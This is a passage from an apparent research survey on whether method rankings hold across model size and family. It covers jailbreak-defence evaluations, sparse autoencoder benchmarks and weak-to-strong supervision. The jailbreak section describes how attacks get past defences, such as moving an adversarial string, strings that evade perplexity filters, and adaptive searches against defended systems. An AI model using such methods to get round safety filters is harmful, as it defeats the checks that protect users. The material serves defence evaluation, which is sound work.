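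*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, with 74 prompts for each combination of model and defence. Having DeepSeek-R1 check each answer worked best on every model. This defence may have ranked first so consistently because it used the same checker for all six models.

The order of the other defences was less stable. A safety system prompt let through almost no attacks on Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, while a method that samples several answers and takes the safest consensus let through about 13–15%. On Llama 3.2 3B, the system prompt let through about 39%, close to the 42% for input filtering, the weakest defence overall. With 74 prompts, both rates have a standard error of about 6 points, so they are effectively tied. The undefended models faced different prompts,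 so the study cannot measure how much any defence helped.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026) report a sharper difference between models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, but their smaller comparison is weak evidence. They tested four defences on two models with 20 prompts each. On Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrasing and a safety reminder in the system prompt each cut attack success from 45% to 5%. On Mistral 7B, the reminder cut it from 50% to 10%, but paraphrasing raised it to 60%, or from 10 successes to 12.

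Each model paraphrased its own prompts, so the defence differed slightly between the two models. The scoring program also counted some refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly apostrophes, and most of the errors Niloy and Rahaman identified involved Llama 3.1 8B. In their main experiment, using a different judge lowered that model's measured attack success from 40.8% to 18.4%. A defence could therefore appear to help just by changing how the model words a refusal.

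The best evidence for a stable order comes from combinations of defences. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, drew on 15 defences and measured how much they reduced the success of five attacks, averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The best single input filter cut it by 80%, and the best single change to the prompt by only 18%. They then retested three recommended combinations on newer models with a different set of harmful requests. The average reduction in attack success, in percent, was:

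| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five filters and a prompt change | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Four filters | 94.6 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| Two filters | 86.7 | 90.4 | 84.8 |

The order held on both newer models. This is unsurprising because the largest combination adds another filter and the prompt change to everything in the second, so it is unlikely to stop fewer attacks. Luo and Han did not retest the individual defences, whose order could more easily have changed.

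Other broad studies add little evidence on whether rankings are stable. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) tests defences against 19 attacks, but only on Vicuna 7B. Wang and colleagues found that defences acting on the prompt worked inconsistently across small models and attacks. Adversarial training helped against attacks like those used in training, but not against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Howe's models similarly failed when the attack string moved to the start.

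### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

If the best defence differs between models, a developer could test every candidate defence on each new model or reuse the one chosen for a similar model. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried the second approach on 82 models from 24 providers. They asked every model the same questions, converted the answers into vectors, and measured the distance between two models as the root mean square distance between their vectors.

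The defence was a single example of a refused attack, placed before each prompt. For each of 23 models, Helm and colleagues chose the best of 220 examples, then tried the chosen examples on other models. On 30 models for which they had already optimized a defence for another model from the same provider, the results were:

| Source of the defence | Drop in attack success, keyword judge | Drop in attack success, AI judge |
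|---|---|---|
| Model with the most similar answers | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| Model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |

Similar behaviour was therefore a better guide than a shared provider, but its advantage shrank from 4.1 points to 0.9 when an AI judge replaced a search for refusal phrases. Under the phrase search, borrowing from the same provider was no better than using a random example.

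On the models for which Helm and colleagues had optimized it, the defence also reduced the share of harmless requests answered, from 73% to 41% according to the keyword judge and from 68% to 47% according to the AI judge. This loss roughly matched the drop in successful attacks, so the chosen examples may mostly have made models refuse more requests of every kind. The study also covers only one type of defence, so it does not show whether, say, filters and steering would rank in the same order on similar models.

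### Why fixed attacks can make a ranking meaningless

In many comparisons, researchers find attacks that work on an undefended model and reuse them against every defence. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), tests its baseline defences on four models this way. A defence can score well by blocking those particular prompts, even if a slightly altered prompt would get past it. For example, adversarial training against strings at the end of the prompt would do well on a fixed set of such attacks, but poorly once an attacker moved the string to the start. Filters that reject improbable text have a similar weakness. In a small check by Howe and colleagues, one of their search methods produced strings that got past such a filter.

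Fixed attack prompts can also stop working when researchers move to larger models. Every defence then looks nearly perfect, and researchers can't rank the defences. Luo and Han found almost no successful attacks in pilot runs on the strongest proprietary models, which left little to compare.

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows the defence and searches for prompts that beat the whole defended system. The result then depends on how long the attacker searches. Howe and colleagues describe this with a formula in which ρ is the success rate, κ is the attack compute, and c and a depend on the model and its defence:

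ρ / (1 − ρ) = cκ^a

Two defences can swap places if they have different values of a. Suppose defence X has c = 0.01 and a = 1, and defence Y has c = 0.05 and a = 0.5:

| Attack compute κ | Attack success against X | Attack success against Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 33% |

X is better against a casual attacker, and Y is better against a determined one. A test at κ = 4 would rank them correctly for that attack budget but wrongly for a larger one, even on the same model. An adaptive scaling check therefore needs several attack budgets at each model size. It also needs to define equal budgets across sizes, because a search step takes more compute on a larger model.

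Adaptive evaluation can introduce bias if researchers try harder to break a rival's defence than their own. Luo and Han chose their attacks using undefended models, partly to avoid appearing to pick attacks to suit particular defences, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at specific ones. Testing every defended system with the same search procedure and budget reduces the bias from unequal effort, but a general-purpose search may still miss a weakness that someone who had studied the defence would find.

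## Sparse autoencoder designs and the metrics that rank them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts a person might understand. Nobody knows for certain what the right parts are, so researchers have no direct measure of an SAE's quality comparable to counting the attacks that get past a jailbreak defence. They instead rank designs by proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for that quality. A 2026 audit found that several of these metrics cannot reliably rank similar designs, even on one model.

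### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token it reads, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A single number in such a list rarely corresponds to a single concept. An autoencoder rewrites the list, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (the first line) produces z, a list of values called latents, most of them zero. The decoder (the second line) rebuilds the activation as x̂, with each active latent adding its own direction. Ideally, each latent responds to one concept, such as French text. Training minimizes

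loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents available, and L0 is the average number active per token. A higher L0 makes reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison has to match designs on L0.

The main designs differ in how they keep z sparse:

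- ReLU sets negative values to zero and penalizes the sum of the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each token and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries. For example, the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768 must each reconstruct the activation on their own.

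### SAEBench and the Matryoshka lead

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They covered seven designs (these five and two ReLU variants, Gated and P-anneal) with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They scored them on eight metrics:

- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when x̂ replaces x.
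- Automated interpretability measures how well an AI judge can predict when a latent is active from a written description of it.
- Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents identify a labelled concept, such as a profession.
- Absorption measures how often a latent for a general concept stays silent because a more specific latent has taken over.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering another, such as the language people speak there.
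- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. It zeroes the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents most closely linked to one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous biology knowledge and leave other knowledge intact.

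With 65,000 latents on Gemma and L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It trailed TopK and BatchTopK on reconstruction, and ranked fifth of the seven designs when L0 was below 100. Most papers that propose a new design evaluate it mainly by reconstruction at a given sparsity, which would have favoured BatchTopK here. At L0 above 200, Matryoshka often lost its advantage.

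Matryoshka's lead on separating concepts grew with dictionary size. Between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption got worse for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most designs, while Matryoshka's generally rose. A test on small dictionaries would therefore have understated its advantage. Karvonen and colleagues say that only Matryoshka improved at separating concepts as dictionaries grew, but their detailed SCR results show that ReLU improved too, though it started with the lowest score of any design. They trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per latent, which may explain part of the decline.

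### Why larger dictionaries split and absorb concepts

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and uses only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although none of its latents represents blue alone.

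Leask and colleagues moved latents between GPT-2 autoencoders of different sizes. Some latents from the larger autoencoder improved the smaller one's reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller one lacked. Others helped only when they replaced existing latents. Some of these resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's latents at once, which suggests they were combinations of them. A larger autoencoder therefore adds new concepts and recombines old ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

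Absorption has a similar cause. Every pig is a mammal, so activating both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent is redundant. The autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Anyone who used the second latent to detect mammals would miss the pigs. A larger dictionary has room for more latents as specific as "pig".

Matryoshka's nested dictionaries discourage this. If "mammal" is among the first 2,048 latents and "pig" is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct pigs without the "pig" latent, so "mammal" needs to stay active for them. Keeping general latents active uses part of the sparsity budget, which probably explains some of Matryoshka's poorer reconstruction.

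*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found another drawback of wider dictionaries. Their latents responded less reliably to text similar to the text that usually activates them. This held for every design tested, on both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. The results were too noisy to support strong claims about which design was best.

### How much a score varies on one autoencoder

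*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six evaluations from SAEBench: sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It did not audit absorption or unlearning.

Chanin first ran each evaluation five times, with different seeds, on the same JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder never changed, so any variation was noise from the evaluation itself. "Top-50" means that the evaluation used the 50 most relevant latents:

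| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, top-5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, top-1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
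| TPP, top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is the smallest gap between two autoencoders, each evaluated once, that would be significant at the 95% level:

minimum reliable difference = t × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Here s is the standard deviation, and √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The multiplier t is 2.78 rather than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. A gap of 0.005 on sae-probes is therefore too small to show that one autoencoder is better. On TPP top-50, the gap would have to be almost as large as the average score to show this.

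Averaging repeated evaluations lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula puts it at about 2.3 s for three evaluations of each autoencoder and 1.5 s for five, although the paper gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s.

Evaluation noise is too small to explain Matryoshka's lead on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues describe margins of 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Chanin measured the minimum reliable difference on SCR top-20, the setting Karvonen and colleagues featured, at about 12% of the average score. This comparison does not establish whether SCR measures the right thing.

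### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 checkpoints. When the evaluation zeroed 50 or more latents, SCR and TPP scores fell during training for all four. At the standard setting of ten latents, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders. Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are faulty, because training should make an autoencoder better.

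I don't think the decline proves that by itself. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and the pressure for sparsity causes absorption, so an autoencoder could really get worse at separating concepts as it trains. Either way, the decline affects the ranking of designs. At the setting Karvonen and colleagues featured, SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders but rose slightly for one Matryoshka autoencoder, so the size of Matryoshka's lead depends partly on how long training lasts.

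### A test with known features

Stronger evidence against the two metrics comes from artificial data. Chanin used a dataset in which each activation is a sum of some of 16,384 known directions (features). Many features form trees in which a feature can appear only when its parent does, as "pig" can appear only with "mammal". Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. To measure their true quality, Chanin matched each learned direction to a known one, using no known direction twice, and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs, where 1 means the directions are identical.

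The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric's ranking of the 35 autoencoders and their true ranking:

| Metric | Fewest latents used | Most latents used |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features (top-1, top-16) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing for combinations of features (top-1, top-16) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP (top-10, top-500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| SCR (top-10, top-500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

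These results are for features common enough that the autoencoders should have learned them. Sparse probing tracked true quality fairly well. TPP, at its standard setting of ten latents, did not track it at all. SCR looks acceptable at ten latents, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to score worse on SCR.

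Sparse probing has its own weaknesses. At top-16, almost every trained autoencoder identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probes also don't test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions in a real autoencoder, so that each latent added the wrong direction, scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A design that improved only the decoder would therefore not score higher on sae-probes, the most reliable metric in the audit.

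Chanin could not run RAVEL or automated interpretability on the artificial data because both need real language. The artificial activations are also built as sums of separate directions, and some concepts in a real model may not be represented that way.

Matryoshka leads on five metrics in SAEBench. Its leads on SCR and TPP are now doubtful, and the audit did not check its lead on absorption. Its other two leads, on sparse probing and RAVEL, are on metrics that held up better.

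### Telling similar designs apart

Most new designs are small changes to existing ones. To see whether the metrics could detect such changes, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step sampled. A score passed if differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of its variation, which noise alone would produce less than once in 1,000 trials.

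Only seven of 34 scores passed. Four were basic measures of reconstruction and of how many latents ever become active. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. Even these seven did not all rank the same variant first. For every seed, the variant with one sampled dictionary scored best on the four basic measures, while the variant with two scored best on sae-probes with five latents.

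Chanin also measured agreement between the metrics. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 on the four very different autoencoders from the training test but only 0.08 on the four similar ones. Sparse probing with one latent and with ten gave rankings with a correlation of −0.4. Each correlation is based on only four autoencoders, so individual values are weak evidence, but an average of 0.08 is close to the zero expected from unrelated rankings. Some disagreement is legitimate because a design can trade reconstruction for better separation of concepts.

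### Whether training finds the same dictionary twice

Another way to judge a design is to train it again with a new seed and see whether the same latents return. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. They then compared designs at the same dictionary size:

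| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Latents that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Latents that reappear in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Ranking these designs by reproducibility almost exactly reverses their ranking by reconstruction. About 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so more training does not remove the instability. But the unstable latents matter less than you would expect from their number, because they mostly respond to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them hardly affected reconstruction.

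Reproducibility also depends on the training method. *Aligned Training* (2026) made both ReLU and TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents more consistent across seeds on Gemma 2 2B.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known features to test whether reproducible dictionaries are also correct. Across designs and settings, consistency between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, which makes it a useful sign on real models, where the true directions are unknown. However, duplicate latents can inflate consistency. On Pythia 160M, removing the penalty on similar latents from the paper's own method made it slightly more consistent, but the dictionary then contained more than 3,000 duplicates.

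Their artificial data also show a rank reversal with dictionary size. The figures are the average correlation between the learned latents' values and the true ones, when all features were equally common:

| True features | 3,072 | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| TopK | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

TopK was slightly ahead with the fewest features but fell far behind when that number doubled. Choi and colleagues used a million training examples at every size, so a shortage of data may have contributed to the decline.

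### What researchers have checked across base-model size

A ranking must be reliable at one scale before anyone can test whether it holds across scales. Suppose one design truly beats another by 0.02 on TPP top-50 at two model sizes. With the noise Chanin measured, a single evaluation of each design would rank them in the wrong order about 25% of the time. The rankings at the two sizes would then differ about 38% of the time, even though the true order is the same. Variation between training runs would make this worse.

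SAEBench is only a weak test of whether rankings of sparse autoencoder designs hold across base models. Reconstruction followed similar trends on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the metric to work. If so, the result is weak evidence about the designs. The two models also come from different families, so scale is not the only difference between them.

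Matryoshka's lead on sparse probing also did not appear in Choi and colleagues' results on small models. On Pythia 160M and GPT-2 Small, Matryoshka scored about 0.01 below BatchTopK on the sae-probes tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B and found that dictionary size had similar effects in both, but they used only one existing series of autoencoders, so this comparison did not rank designs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained a set better suited to comparing designs across models, with five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three base models.

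The most careful check of model size compares just two designs. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed how the encoder scores a latent. An ordinary encoder's score grows with the length of the activation vector, so a long vector can activate latents whose directions match it poorly. Many language models rescale activations before using them, which removes most of the information in their length. The new score is

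score = ‖x‖^a × cos(x, w)

where w is the latent's encoder direction, leaving out a scaling factor and an offset. With a = 1, the score depends fully on length, as in an ordinary encoder, and with a = 0 it depends only on direction. Training chose a value of about 0.26 when all latents shared one exponent.

Naihin and Stambler compared this design with standard BatchTopK on three sizes of Qwen3 and three dictionary sizes, with three seeds for each combination. The new design's average lead on top-1 sparse probing was 5.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 11.7 at 4 billion and 9.2 at 8 billion. Averaged over seeds, it led by at least 4.7 points in all nine combinations of model and dictionary size. This exceeds Chanin's 3.5-point threshold for single evaluations, although Chanin measured the noise on a different model. The ranking of the two designs on this metric therefore seems stable from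 1.7 to 8 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family.

The lead varied more across model families. On Gemma 2 2B it was 3.4 points. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to Gemma's short activation vectors (2,304 numbers), but the lead was larger on the smallest Qwen3 model, whose vectors are even shorter (2,048). The new design lost its advantage in the deep layers of Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B and Falcon 7B, which are similar in size to the Qwen3 models but rescale activations differently.

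## Separating parameter count, capability gap and model family

Because Naihin and Stambler tested three sizes of Qwen3 as well as other model families, they could see that their design's lead depended more on family than on size. Many scaling checks only compare models in a single series from small to large, in which parameter count, capability gap and sometimes model family all change together.

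### Why one line is not enough

If researchers keep the same supervisor and use larger and larger students from one model family, the student's ability and the capability gap rise by the same amount at every step, so researchers cannot tell from those runs which of the two changed a ranking.

Suppose four models have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and model 1 supervises each of the others. Method A leads method B by 3 points when the student is model 2, ties when it is model 3 and trails by 3 points when it is model 4. A may lose its lead because the gap is wider or because the student is more able. Having model 3 supervise model 4 would separate these explanations, because the gap is as narrow as in the first pair and the student is the same as in the last. If A leads by 3 points there, the gap caused the reversal, and a better supervisor would restore A's lead. If A still trails by 3 points,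 the student's ability caused the reversal, and a better supervisor would not help.

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, ran a grid of this kind with six Pythia models. Each model supervised every larger one on Quartz, a set of questions with two possible answers. The table shows the accuracy of the three largest students after plain training on the supervisor's labels, in percent:

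| Supervisor | 1B student | 1.4B student | 2.8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 50.9 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| 160M | 50.6 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| 410M | 56.2 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| 1B | – | 58.9 | 61.5 |
| 1.4B | – | – | 67.9 |
| Correct labels | 63.4 | 68.8 | 73.4 |

Enlarging the student and weakening the supervisor both widened the gap. Enlarging the student mostly left accuracy unchanged, but weakening the supervisor lowered the largest student's accuracy by almost 18 points. The effect of a wider gap depended on which model changed, as it did for PGR on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues.

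Agrawal and colleagues also compared a single supervisor with their own method, which combines several copies of the weak model, each trained to correct the mistakes of earlier copies. Their method scored higher in all 15 pairs, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. But in the nine pairs with the two smallest supervisors, both methods scored within about 3 points of guessing, so only the other six pairs give useful evidence about which method is better.

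*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when a 3-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion one than when a 1.5-billion model supervised a 3-billion one, and attributes the difference to the stronger student. But the supervisor had also doubled in size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the student from that of the supervisor.

### Size as a measure of ability

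That paper infers capability gaps from parameter counts, which is risky even within one family. On Quartz, the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters both scored about 50%, so there was no measurable gap even though one is more than twice the size of the other.

Parameter counts are even less reliable across model families. Agrawal and colleagues repeated part of the original weak-to-strong experiment with GPT-2 models and added Qwen-1.8B as the largest model. Qwen-1.8B is similar in size to GPT-2-xl (about 1.5 billion parameters), but its accuracy was very different when both were trained on correct labels. It also recovered less of the performance gap. If the results were plotted against parameter count, weak-to-strong training would seem to get abruptly worse between 1.5 and 1.8 billion parameters. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen's greater ability and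 conclude that capability distinguishes weak models from strong ones better than size does.

### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure of a capability gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same benchmark. If both models have learned the task from correct labels, this difference is the denominator of performance gap recovered (PGR). The score difference is easy to interpret, but it fails when a benchmark is so hard that both models guess or so easy that both are nearly perfect. Equal differences in score also may not mean equal differences in ability.

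Item-response models address this by estimating how difficult each benchmark is along with how able each model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. With α = 1, raising a score from 60% to 80% takes an increase in C of 0.98, while raising it from 95% to 99% takes 1.65, so the 4-point difference is the larger capability gap. The method can also compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

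Its main weakness is that it describes each model by a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two models with the same C can therefore perform very differently on the task used in a scaling check. The estimates also vary in precision. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which rates 782 models in a similar way, the standard error ranged from 0.033 to 3.337. A thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), argues that common ways of estimating capability from benchmarks do not sufficiently separate it from model scale.

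Elo ratings come from contests between models and don't require an answer key, which makes them useful for open-ended tasks. But Chatbot Arena ratings depend on which answers people like, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this makes them a distorted measure of intelligence.

Models with different general Elo scores may also be equally skilled at the task being tested. Engels and colleagues treat skill at a game as flat until a model's general Elo is high enough for it to play, then rising linearly, then flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows. They saw this pattern when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game. Two models 200 points apart in general Elo could be equally good at that game if both were on the same flat stretch.

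The general measures mostly agree when models differ a lot. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index based on the method of Ho and colleagues had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena Elo across 53 models. *Messier* (2026) fitted an item-response model to a separate collection of results from AI agents and got a rank correlation of 0.84 with that index across 74 models. If abilities are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.84 means that the two measures order about one pair of models in six differently. This agreement is good enough to establish that a gap is wide, but not that two models are equally able. A score on the task itself is safer for matching models, with a general index as a second check.

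### What changes with the family

Switching model families can change the pretraining data, tokenizer, architecture and any earlier post-training all at once. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) separated one of these factors from model size. It found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster and may then suddenly fall, such as cases in an epidemic. Because capability rises with release date and post-training, the paper could not attribute the correlation to any one of the three.

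They therefore tested Llama 3.1 at 70 and 405 billion parameters, each with and without post-training. On epidemics that ended in a fall, larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse than either alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of these epidemics at 70 billion parameters and on 63% at 405 billion. Someone who compared only a small pretrained model with a large chat model would have attributed all of the added error to scale.

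Even successive model generations from one developer can behave like different families. *CompassOPD* (2026) studied distillation, in which a stronger teacher trains a weaker student. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student kept improving with a Qwen3 teacher but soon stopped improving with a Qwen3.5 teacher, even after first learning to imitate that teacher's answers. Two Qwen3.5 teachers whose average scores were 16.7 points apart produced almost the same gain, so the capability gap mattered much less here than the change of family.

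Models in one family also tend to make the same kinds of mistakes. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, had an AI model label the errors that small and large models made on mathematics problems, then ranked the types of error by frequency. They pooled the errors of three small models and compared that ranking with the ranking for a much larger model:

| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation | Shared among the ten commonest errors |
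|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.91 | 9 |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 9 |
| Llama | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.46 | 4 |
| Qwen | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 4 |

Each small model on its own matched the large model in its family less well, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.84, but still much better than the pooled models from the other family did. Wu and colleagues suggest that shared architecture, tokenizers and training are responsible but did not test this. If the same pattern holds for alignment failures, a method that works by correcting particular mistakes should carry over better within a family than between families. However, these results concern rankings of errors, which can be stable even if rankings of methods are not.

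### How similar the supervisor and student are

A supervisor can teach a student only what the student does not already know, so it matters whether the two make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same answer, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two. If two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, CAPA is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A score of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

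Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but was still significant, so much of the apparent effect of similarity was due to the accuracy gap.

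This is weaker evidence about families than it first seems. On any one task, similarity varied little among the 12 pairs, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between tasks. Goel and colleagues also dropped several weaker supervisors after some of their students got worse. The remaining "weak" supervisors had already learned the tasks and were on average 4.1 points more accurate than the students were at the start.

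Goel and colleagues' detailed results show a clearer effect of the student's own family. They also trained a copy of each student on correct labels. Where the supervisor was right and this copy was wrong, Gemma students gave the right answer 47% of the time, Llama students 41% and Qwen students 38%. Where the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, Qwen students gave the right answer 74% of the time, Llama students 72% and Gemma students 70%. Gemma students apparently learned more from their supervisors, while Qwen students relied more on what they already knew. The pattern was nearly the same under all four supervisors, and sharing a family with the supervisor made no consistent difference. The students differed somewhat in ability, which may explain part of the difference between families.

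Similarity also affects AI judges. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. If a scaling check uses one judge for several families, the judge's bias towards similar models could look like a difference between methods.

### A crossed design

Separating the variables takes several short comparisons in place of one long line. Researchers would run every method in each of these:

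| What varies | What stays the same | Example (supervisor → student) | Can open models fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student size | Gap and family | Qwen 2.5: 0.5B → 3B, then 7B → 72B | Yes, after adjusting the supervisors to equalize the gaps |
| Gap | Student and family | Qwen 2.5: 0.5B, 3B and 14B → 32B | Yes, within the range of one family |
| Family | Ability of both models | Qwen → Qwen, Llama → Llama, Gemma → Gemma | Approximately |
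| Whether the families match | Student and supervisor's ability | Qwen → Qwen, Llama → Qwen | Approximately |
| Gap, beyond what people can check | Supervisor | People → a model that surpasses them | No, unless the answers can be checked another way |

The model sizes in the first row are only starting points, because the capability gaps have to be measured. Researchers can narrow or widen a gap by training the supervisor for more or less time, as Liu and Alahi did. A half-trained large supervisor may make different mistakes from a fully trained small one, so it is also worth reporting how similar the models' mistakes are. This similarity may change in this row anyway, since Goel and colleagues found across 130 models that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

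In the first row, the student's ability increases along with its size. To test parameter count alone, researchers could compare a fully trained small student with a partly trained larger one that scores the same.

Models from different families can be matched only approximately, because two models that are equal on one benchmark usually differ on another. Repeating a comparison with a second family is still useful. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) first used Qwen 2.5 for both teachers and students, then switched to Gemma 2 teachers. The larger Gemma teacher did at least as well as the smaller one on four of five tasks, which agreed with the Qwen results. The students were still Qwen models, so the switch tested only the effect of changing the teacher's family.

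Comparisons such as DPO against SFT on a fixed dataset do not use a weaker model as a supervisor, so the rows that vary the capability gap or match model families do not apply. Model size and family still need separate tests, with the same training procedure throughout.

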